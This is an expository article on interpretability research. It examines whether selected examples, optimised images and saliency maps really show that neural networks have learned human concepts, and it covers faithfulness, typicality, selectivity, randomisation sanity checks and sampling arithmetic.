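# Do selected examples and saliency maps show that a neural network has learned human concepts?

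## What is being claimed when an example is said to show a concept inside a network?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit the data, but the finished weights have no labels. Researchers therefore construct post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a network produced after training. Often the explanation is an example, such as a photograph with a red patch over a dog's face, from which a researcher concludes that the network has learned the concept "dog". Another researcher might show a row of photographs that all contain wheels and strongly activate the same part of the network, and conclude that it has learned the concept "wheel".

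A semantic concept, as Schwalbe (2022) defines it in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, is any notion that natural language can describe: an object such as "person", a texture such as "striped", a property of a scene such as "rainy". Claims to have found such concepts make up a good part of the field. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had a language model sort 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with concept-based explanations and 18% with heat maps and related methods, with some overlap. (On 25 answers that the researchers checked by hand, they agreed with the language model 88% of the time.)

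### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A network computes in layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before and passes the results on. Suppose an "image" has just three pixels, with brightness $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ between 0 and 1, and the first layer computes two numbers from them:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = x_3$$

The output is a score for some class, say "dog": $S = 4h_1 - h_2$.

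Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are units. A unit is any part of a network that gives one number per input, called its activation. For the image (0.9, 0.8, 0.5), the activations are 0.7 and 0.5 and the score is 2.3. The pair (0.7, 0.5) is the layer's representation of the image. It is a point in a plane, and we can measure how far it lies along either axis or any other arrow in that plane. Along the arrow (0.6, 0.8), the distance is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.82. Such an arrow is called a direction, and it also counts as a unit because it gives one number per input.

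Real classifiers are much larger. The one that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* has eight layers and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. In its first five layers, the units are filters that slide over the image and return a grid of activations, one per position. Researchers usually take the peak or the sum to get a single number. Zeiler and Fergus looked at examples and, from these, described layer 2 as responding to edges and colours, layer 3 to textures, layer 4 to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to entire objects.

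### Saliency maps

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, is a heat map over one input that scores how much each part mattered to an output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, obtained one from the gradient. They began with a score that is a plain weighted sum of the pixels, where the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. The score of a deep network is no such sum, but in the neighbourhood of any one image $x_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

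$$S(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The map shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel. For a colour image, it shows the largest absolute value across the colour channels. Computing the whole map takes a single backward pass through the network.

In the three-pixel classifier, at the image (0.9, 0.8, 0.5), a small increase in $x_1$ or $x_2$ raises the score by four times the increase, and a small increase in $x_3$ lowers the score by the amount of the increase. The gradient is therefore (4, 4, −1). The map shows absolute values, (4, 4, 1), so it has two bright pixels and a dim one, and it hides the fact that the third pixel counts against the class. Darkening the second pixel to 0.05 brings $x_1 + x_2$ below 1, so $h_1$ becomes zero and small changes to either pixel leave it there. The gradient becomes (0, 0, −1) and the map (0, 0,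 1). The weights have not changed, and both maps are correct, since each gives the effect of a tiny change to one particular image. But it would be wrong to conclude from the second map that the classifier ignores its first two pixels.

Occlusion makes a large change to the input instead of a tiny one. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a pomeranian's face, the probability fell sharply and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball", matching the ball that was also in the picture. In the three-pixel case, blanking either of the first two pixels of the original image lowers the score by 2.8 points, while blanking the third raises it by 0.5.

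Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Each filter $k$ in that layer slides over its input and produces a grid of activations $A^k$. The method averages the gradient of the class score over that grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the results, and keeps the positive part, $\max(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The resulting map is coarse (14 × 14 cells in the networks VGG and AlexNet), so software enlarges it to fit the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps were very similar to occlusion maps and took orders of magnitude less computation.

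Each of these maps concerns one input and one output, and none is labelled with a concept. If the warm colours lie on a dog's ears, the viewer supplies the word "ears". Schwalbe objects that heat maps are inherently local and give no insight into how a network encodes anything internally.

### Top-activating examples

Top-activating examples start from a unit. A researcher runs a large set of images through the network and keeps the few on which the unit's activation is highest. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote this as

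$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \; \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a layer's representation of image $x$, $e_i$ is the axis belonging to unit $i$, and $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of images held back from training. Put any other vector $v$ in place of $e_i$ and the formula returns the top-activating examples of a direction. Szegedy and colleagues tried random directions, and to the eye the results were as coherent as those for single units: one random direction in a network for handwritten digits collected digits with a loop at the lower left. So a tidy row of images is poor evidence that the unit behind it is special.

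In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied units more systematically by running about 200,000 images through two classifiers. For each unit, they showed online workers the 60 images that activated it most, cropped to the relevant region. The workers named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit. In each layer, around 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the images. Published figures tend to show far fewer than 60 images per unit; Zeiler and Fergus, for example, printed nine. Instead of selecting images from a dataset, researchers can also optimise one from scratch to maximise the activation of a neuron or channel, or a class score, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe in *Feature Visualization*.

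### Four claims behind one picture

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They labelled unit 150 of its last convolutional layer "airplane". The training labels included "runway" and "hangar", but none was for airplanes as objects. The paper illustrates units like this one with the five images that activate each most strongly. A reader can take such images, or a heat map, to support at least four different claims.

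*Faithfulness* is the claim that the picture reflects the trained model. If it does, a model with different weights should give a different picture. A picture may look sensible for reasons unconnected with training, so a lack of faithfulness can go unnoticed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses of the time found regions "predictive" of social emotions in a dead fish. It lists saliency methods among those that can give plausible results for networks with random weights. Yet when Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

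Another claim is *typicality*, that the examples are representative of what activates the unit. Top-activating examples are, by definition, the ones that activate it most strongly. Sixty images out of 200,000 are the top 0.03%, and if the unit is also moderately active on thousands of others, the sixty don't show what those others contain.

*Selectivity* is the claim that the unit responds to the concept and little else. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, tie the whole meaning of a unit to this: whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with the English concept. Two shares measure the correlation. P(concept | active) is the share of inputs activating the unit that show the concept, and P(active | concept) is the share of inputs showing the concept that activate the unit. Zhou's workers in effect estimated P(concept | active) for the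 top images only. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), showing raters the highly activating inputs is perhaps still the most common check on a unit's label, and inputs outside that group never affect the score. (Zhou and colleagues call the resulting share precision, whereas *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* calls it recall.)

Bau and colleagues tested unit 150 on far more than five pictures. On ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a threshold on the unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate on airplanes and the rate of correct rejections on everything else, and guessing scores 50%. This result shows that the unit activates more for airplanes, but it is weaker evidence that the unit activates for little else. Airplanes fill two of the 1,000 classes.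 As an illustration, if both rates were 85.6%, then in a set with one image per class the unit would pick out about 1.7 of the 2 airplanes and about 144 of the 998 other images, so P(concept | active) would be around 1%. A stricter threshold would probably raise that share but miss more airplanes.

The last claim is *use*, meaning that the concept plays a part in the network's decisions. Zeiler and Fergus found that the most active unit can detect one thing while the classifier's output depends on another. In a photograph of a car, the most active unit of the fifth layer picked out the text on the bodywork, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the most active unit picked out people's faces, but the output depended on the dog. A similar problem arises with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a layer's activations. Joshi, Mueller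 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the rest of the computation depends on it.

### Leavitt and Morcos's argument

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, were probably the first to state the problem generally, for both heat maps and single units. They cite earlier calls for rigour, and Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed an "implicit assumption" in the habit of inspecting units one at a time. Leavitt and Morcos name two assumptions that researchers too often leave unverified: that a method faithfully represents meaningful properties of the model, and that individual examples faithfully represent the phenomenon they illustrate. These amount to faithfulness and typicality. They add that pictures of single units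 also encourage people to believe that a neuron handles a clearly defined part of the task and that its behaviour is representative of the network's.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that careful people leave such things unchecked partly because the pictures are appealing. An evocative graphic produces a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it is faithful, so they advise more scepticism the more intuitive a result feels. Inspection by eye also leads to cherry-picking, which they stress can be unintentional, as when a researcher browses hundreds of units and prints the handful that make sense. Researchers can also see what they already believe in the images, as in a Rorschach test. Because no one can look at enough models and inputs to settle a question this way, Leavitt and Morcos ask for quantitative evidence.

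Their opening example shows how intuition from low dimensions can fail in high ones. Draws from a one-dimensional bell curve cluster around the centre, but in 100 dimensions nearly all draws lie in a thin shell about ten standard deviations away from it. The last convolutional layer in Bau's classifier has 512 units, so its activations lie in a space with even more dimensions.

As a remedy they take one vague idea about feature-selective neurons (units that respond to a particular feature, such as curves) and sharpen it in stages:

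- Very weak: such neurons are the foundation of network function. Nobody can say what observation would refute this.
- Weak: if feature selectivity is important, feature-selective neurons should exist. This could turn out false, but it has no baseline for how many would exist by chance, and existence says little about importance.
- Average: if selectivity is necessary for the best test accuracy, then ablating (silencing) selective neurons should lower accuracy.
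- Strong: ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. A rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread over many neurons, predicts a larger drop from removing a "curve" direction than from removing single units.

A row of airplane photographs supports a weak hypothesis, that the network has a unit that responds most strongly to these images. Even the strong version of the hypothesis has a limitation. Leavitt and Morcos note that silencing a unit in a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn such units in the first place.

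They write that intuition is essential for building understanding and that, all else being equal, an intuitive method is preferable to an unintuitive one. They want researchers to start from their intuitions and then test them. On that view, five pictures of airplanes are an excellent reason to test whether unit 150 detects airplanes.

The complaint still applies. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, judge that methods that intervene on a network's internals come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, with hypotheses that range from weakly to moderately falsifiable. They also find that many proposed features affect several behaviours, or change behaviour on one input but not on a similar one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported.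 That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which may just be a convention of the field.

### Which test bears on which claim

| Claim | Kind of test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: the map reflects the trained model | Randomised baseline: repeat the analysis on a network with random weights | The map looks much the same |
| Typicality: the examples are representative of the unit | Sample inputs from the whole range of activations | Moderately activating inputs show something else |
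| Selectivity: the unit responds to the concept and little else | Label many inputs and measure P(concept given active) and P(active given concept) | Many activating inputs lack the concept, or many inputs with the concept leave the unit inactive |
| Use: the network uses the concept in its decisions | Intervention: alter the concept in the scene, or silence the unit, and record the output | The output stays the same |

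Evidence for the claim in one row does not establish the claim in the next. Labelled images, however many, show an association between a unit and a concept, and Joshi and colleagues argue that an association cannot support a claim about what would happen under an intervention. The 85.6% for unit 150 is therefore evidence about the unit's selectivity, but it does not show whether the network uses the unit. Bau and colleagues had to remove units to test that. Even if silencing a unit leaves the output unchanged, the network could still depend on the concept, because another unit may carry the same information. Altering the scene avoids this problem but does not reveal which unit was involved.

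## How can well-chosen examples mislead about what a unit responds to?

To make a figure of a unit's top-activating examples, a researcher chooses a dataset, a unit, a few inputs to show, and a name for what those inputs have in common. Any of these choices can make the name seem to fit the unit better than it does, and the figure seldom shows how many alternatives the researcher passed over.

### The arithmetic of choosing examples

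Choosing the inputs is enough on its own. Suppose a researcher reads a set of heat maps as "the network looks at the dog's ears", and this reading fits only 10% of images. In a batch of 100 images, the chance of finding at least four that fit is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{100-k} \approx 0.99$$

If an interpretation of a unit fits only 10% of images, someone who looks through 100 images will almost certainly find enough matches to fill a four-panel figure. Likewise, if 10% of a layer's units have a clear theme, someone who looks through 100 units will almost certainly find at least four that do.

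Top-activating examples look safer, because a fixed rule picks them. But the rule picks from the extreme, where a weak preference looks like a strong one. Take 100,000 photographs, of which 1,000 contain wheels. On the photographs without wheels, let a unit's activations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On those with wheels, let them follow the same curve moved up by 2. The expected counts are:

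| Activation above | Photographs with wheels | Photographs without wheels | P(wheel given active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | 3 | 88% |
| 2 | 500 | 2,252 | 18% |
| 1 | 841 | 15,707 | 5% |

Four out of five photographs that activate the unit above a threshold of 2 have no wheel. But of the nine photographs that activate it most, typically eight or nine contain wheels, so a reader who sees only those nine will call it a wheel detector.

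Choosing units at random prevents browsing, but the sample must also be large enough. Suppose the examples look right for a share $p$ of the units in a layer. The probability that $n$ randomly chosen units all look right is $p^n$, so $n$ successes out of $n$ exclude, at 95% confidence, only values of $p$ below $0.05^{1/n}$. For five units that bound is 0.55, which means that a layer in which little more than half the units look right would still give five out of five about one time in twenty. To exclude a rate below 95% at the same confidence, a researcher needs 59 successes out of 59.

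### Random units, top three images

In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) checked their model in a way that is fairly typical of careful practice. Their model, SALF-CBM, adds a layer to an image classifier and trains each unit of that layer to match a concept named in advance. Because the names are set before anyone looks at the images, nobody can invent a theme afterwards. They trained versions on ImageNet, Places365 (scenes) and CUB-200 (bird species), with 4,741, 2,544 and 370 units in the added layers, respectively. From each layer they picked five units at random and, for each unit, printed the three validation images with the highest activation. They judged that the images corresponded closely to the units' target concepts.

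Because the units were chosen at random, the result supports a claim about the whole layer, not just about hand-picked units. If all five units in a layer look right, the lower bound on the share of that layer's units that would look right is 55%. If all fifteen do, pooling them excludes an average share below about 82% across the three models, which is decent evidence that most units would pass the same check.

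The check still uses only top images. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so three of them are the top 0.006%. We would also expect the fit to be best on these images, because the training procedure cubes the scores before comparing them, to emphasise strong matches between image and concept. A unit could pass this check and behave like the wheel unit above on all the other images.

Benou and Riklin Raviv also ran a user study with 25 raters and a more demanding sample. They ranked units by an automatic interpretability score, then drew ten from the top 30% and ten from the remaining 70%, so that the sample included less promising units. In both groups, Benou and Riklin Raviv's units scored higher than an ordinary classifier's on whether the images shared a concept and whether the label described it. But these raters, too, saw only the five images that most activated each unit.

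### One BERT neuron with several readings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) changed only the dataset, which stayed fixed in everything described so far. The researchers gave BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers, 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random subset of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that the final layer produces at a marker that opens the input, which is a common way to represent a whole sentence. Each of the 768 positions is a neuron.

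The sentences that most activated neuron 221 had different themes in different datasets. In the Quora questions, they asked what particular songs mean. In the question-answering passages, they opened with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or a football club's talks about a new stadium. In the novels, they described characters taking something out, such as a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket. Someone who saw the examples from only one dataset could conclude that the neuron responds to the theme they share.

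To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set held the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset the sentences came from but not which kind of set it was. A pattern could be a topic, a phrase or a feature of form such as length, and it had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

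| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The 14% in the bottom row means that top-activating sentences do have something in common, and the annotators were not simply imagining it. The patterns in those sentences were also larger, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, against 5.1 for random sets. But random directions did as well as neurons, so a shared theme does not make a neuron special, though with so few sets a modest difference between the two could have gone unnoticed. A neuron that stood for one concept would have had one pattern across the four datasets, but the neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns on average,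 after the researchers had merged those that meant the same thing.

Counting each annotator separately, people saw a pattern in about a third of the random sets. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 per direction to 1.6. A researcher who works alone and without random sets for comparison can't tell which of these annotators they resemble.

#### The geometric explanation

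According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, a random direction can collect sentences on one theme because BERT places similar sentences close together and different datasets fill different regions of the embedding space.

A two-dimensional example shows how these combine. Suppose sentences about songs lie around the point (3, 2), sentences about programming around (1, 5), sentences that open with a date around (3, −4), and sentences about chemistry around (0, −2). One dataset contains only songs and programming, and another only dates and chemistry. Sorting each dataset along the horizontal axis puts songs at the top of the first and dates at the top of the second. Both sets of top examples are coherent because each comes from one tight cluster, but the two clusters share only a horizontal coordinate of 3. Sorting along almost any other direction would also put some cluster at the top.

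There is good evidence for separate regions, since a simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, using only its 768 numbers. The evidence for clusters is weaker. For each direction, the researchers compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the full space. If the theme comes from a single cluster, the two distributions should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004). The difference is in the direction expected if themes come from clusters, but both overlaps are small, and the difference was not significant at the 5% level in either Wikipedia dataset alone.

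The illusion doesn't seem to arise only because a few odd sentences dominate every list. Such sentences did fill many places in the Quora data, where one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed that 1%, and again when they removed 10%.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that some directions in BERT have a consistent relationship with particular words across datasets. They sorted the sentences into five equal groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 words occurred in each group. Within a single dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across all five groups for between 23% and 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In all four datasets at once, 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend, compared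 with practically none expected by chance. The trends that hold in every dataset are therefore a small minority of those that one dataset suggests. They also span the whole range of activations, and the researchers doubt that anyone could identify them from the top ten sentences, because a sentence usually involves several concepts and a direction may align with several as well.

The demonstration covers one model and one way of representing sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at earlier layers only informally and left activations for individual words to later work.

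### Random directions

The result for random directions revived an older dispute. Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same result in AlexNet and in their digit network, and concluded that the information lies in the space as a whole rather than in its individual axes. But they admitted that inspecting a few selected inputs does not explain how the network behaves on others.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how closely units matched human concepts instead of judging by eye. They used a set of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared these with the labelled regions. If the overlap was more than 4% of the total area the two covered, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept. A layer's score was the number of different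 concepts for which it had a detector.

Then they rotated the layer. A rotation replaces the original axes with new ones at right angles to each other, without losing any information. In the three-pixel classifier from the previous section, the representation (0.7, 0.5) becomes (0.82, −0.26) when measured along the new axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The next layer can recover the original values exactly. For example, the first is 0.6 × 0.82 − 0.8 × (−0.26) = 0.7. The score for "dog" is therefore still 2.3. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, a rotation would change which concepts the axes match but not how many.

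In the 256-unit last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, the number of different concepts detected fell by 80% after a random rotation of the layer's activations. Smaller rotations reduced it less. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the full rotation on two more AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell substantially in both.

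These findings are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the papers used different tests. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether the top images have anything in common, while Bau and colleagues asked whether the strongest half per cent of regions match a concept on a list. "A loop at the lower left" would pass the first test but score nothing on the second, and Bau and colleagues note that a unit matching a concept missing from their data scores poorly. Their count also falls if many directions match the same concept. *Feature Visualization* reports experience consistent with both papers, in which random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

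So individual units in these image classifiers probably are somewhat special. A measurement over a labelled dataset showed this, and no one could have told from the top images. Newer methods have the same problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders (second networks trained to find meaningful directions) whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations of interpretability.

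### Optimised images

Images that researchers optimise from scratch to activate a unit can also mislead. *Feature Visualization* argues, with good reason, that a dataset photograph contains things that merely accompany whatever activates the unit, whereas nothing in the optimisation favours including them. But *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that the optimised image can be completely unrelated to how the unit behaves on photographs.

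They did this by building a unit with two modes. In a standard photograph classifier they took a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They trained a small additional classifier $E$ to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image, which is easy because optimisation starts from random noise and never arrives at anything like a photograph. Then they wired up three more units, where $k$ is a very large number:

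$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$, which means the unit responds to feathers and ignores doughnuts. During optimisation, $E$ is 0, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$, and the resulting image shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues replaced every unit in the last layer in this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification, they could make the optimised images show anything, including the Mona Lisa.

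A second method needed no classifier. Optimised images usually drive a unit to much higher activations than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. With these components added to another network, all 512 units of a layer had nearly the same optimised image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Geirhos and colleagues say that such sabotage may rarely be plausible, so they tested an unmodified network. If the optimised image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They measured how similar the activations were, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers,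 the optimised images scored near 0, which means that photographs of cats were about as similar to the optimised "cat" image as to photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues grant that, for the early layers, an optimised image can be informative without the fine texture of a photograph. But the low scores continue into layers that researchers describe as detecting parts of objects, where features such as a cat's ears should matter.

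They also proved a limit on what the extremes of a function can tell anyone. A small case shows the idea. Take two units that each compute a weighted sum of two pixels with brightness between 0 and 1:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

Both $f$ and $g$ reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their optimised images are identical. On an image with only the first pixel white, $f$ gives 0.9 and $g$ gives 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing a unit's most and least activating images and their activations does not guarantee that we can tell whether a new input's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, and a real unit may be much easier to predict. But the argument also applies to top-activating photographs, because two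 units can share the same top photographs and respond differently to all the others.

They advise using optimised images for exploration rather than confirmation, and combining them with dataset examples. They add that this combination may not be reliable either, since other researchers have manipulated which photographs rank as activating a unit most strongly.

### Better ways to sample

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any reading on several datasets. This is easy for a network that anyone can download, since it only requires running a different collection of inputs through the network and looking at the top examples again. The second collection has to be of a different kind, because another batch of Quora questions would probably have supported the reading that neuron 221 is about songs. Agreement between datasets does not prove a reading, but testing on just two would have been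 enough to rule out the readings of neuron 221.

Captions can state how the examples were chosen. *Feature Visualization* illustrates random directions with examples labeled as hand-picked for interpretability. In another part of their paper, on tiny image changes that cause misclassification, Szegedy and colleagues say they chose the examples strictly at random, with no selection afterwards. The hand-picked examples show that interpretable random directions exist, while a random sample lets readers estimate how common something is. If a caption also gives the number of units inspected and the number that looked right, readers can do the arithmetic from the start of this section.

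The remaining remedy is to show inputs from all levels of activation. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, took the best single unit in AlexNet for a concept such as "dog" and scored each image by how well the unit's active region overlapped the labelled dog. They set aside the many images that scored zero, sorted the rest by score, and displayed one from each tenth of the range. For dogs and airplanes, the single units' regions made sense only towards the top of the range, even though the images that activated those units most had looked fine. Weighted combinations of units gave sensible regions for most of the examples, often down to the lowest tenth. The display still makes the results look slightly better than they are, because it omits the images that scored zero.

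*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a method for automatically labeling units with words, includes a similar check on its most interpretable units. The labels tended to fit the top 0.1% of images well, but random samples from the top 1% and top 5% began to include images only slightly related to the label. Part of this decline is inevitable. If 0.2% of the images show a concept, then at most 4% of the images in the top 5% can show it, however good the unit is. A mismatch lower in the ranking therefore does not by itself prove a label wrong, and the reader needs to know how common the concept is in the dataset.

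Evidence suggests that networks use a neuron's lower activations as well as its highest ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) estimated how much of a neuron's total effect comes from its most activating inputs. Although each of these inputs has around eight times the effect of an average one, the top 15 out of about 50,000 accounted for only 0.258% of the total on average, and the top 100 for 1.522%. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divided the range of activations into bands and found that different bands of the same neuron get different explanations. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) blanked out one band at a time and measured how the predictions shifted. The results indicated that the network uses activations of all sizes.

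But the bands are not equally informative. In the lowest band, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* often found labels such as "sky or blue", which were nearly the same for most neurons. It describes these activations as unspecialised and less important than the rest. Giving every band equal space would therefore make a good detector look less specific than it is. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) avoids choosing bands by measuring the correlation between a proposed explanation and a neuron's activations over all inputs, so researchers only have to choose the dataset.

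## Does a saliency map depend on what the network has learned?

A saliency map is made for a single image, so it doesn't require selecting top examples. But it can still mislead if it reflects the photograph rather than what the network has learned. A faithful map should change when the network's weights change.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this reasoning into two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and compared the new map with the original after each step. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

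In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled labels of more than 95% of those images. Such a network has only memorised the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If its saliency maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps can't explain how images relate to labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same after the diagnoses are shuffled, it had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

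Besides the gradient and Grad-CAM, they tested several methods that modify the gradient. Integrated Gradients is the most elaborate. It averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a baseline $\bar{x}$, usually black, to the actual image $x$, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

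The first test gave these results:

| Method | Computation | Map after randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change to each pixel | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's activations | Changes |
| Gradient × input | Each pixel's gradient times its brightness | Keeps the object's shape, loses the signs |
| Integrated Gradients | The formula above | Keeps the object's shape, loses the signs |
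| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at every max(0, ·) on the way back | Hardly changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation times Grad-CAM | Hardly changes |

The results were similar for networks trained on shuffled labels. Gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but for a network that had memorised random labels they still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its Guided Backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the map for the same network with all its weights randomised.

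The rows about lost signs show how people can miss a change when they compare maps by eye. In the maps from Integrated Gradients, a bird remained recognisable after several blocks of the network were given random weights. Yet the rank correlation with the original map, which compares how the two maps rank the pixels, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. It stayed high only when Adebayo and colleagues took absolute values first. The shape remains because the method multiplies by the input. For example, the background of a handwritten digit is black, so its pixels have the value 0, and the product there is 0 whatever the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random vectors and finding that the structure of the input still dominated.

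### The edge detector as a control

An edge detector uses a fixed formula to mark sharp changes in brightness, with no network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found them strikingly similar, especially the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. The edges also fell on things that seem relevant to the class, such as the outline of an animal. Crisp outlines in the right place are therefore no evidence of learning, because an edge detector produces them without using a network.

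A row of pixels shows how edges can get into a map without any training. Let the brightness be 0.2 up to some point and 0.8 after it. A filter with three arbitrarily chosen weights slides along the row, and the score is the sum of its activations:

$$h_i = \max(0,\; -2x_{i-1} + 3x_i - 0.5x_{i+1}), \qquad S = \sum_i h_i$$

Where the brightness is even, the sum inside the brackets is half the brightness, so the filter is active. Only at the last dark pixel does it turn negative (−0.4 + 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.2). Each pixel feeds into three neighbouring positions, so its gradient is the sum of the three weights, 0.5, unless one of those positions is inactive. From left to right across the jump, the gradients are

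$$\ldots,\; 0.5,\; 0.5,\; 2.5,\; -2.5,\; 1,\; 0.5,\; 0.5,\; \ldots$$

The map is flat everywhere except at the edge. Adebayo and colleagues derived the same behaviour for a single layer with a random two-dimensional filter, and tentatively suggested that deep networks behave similarly.

### What if the random network's map is right?

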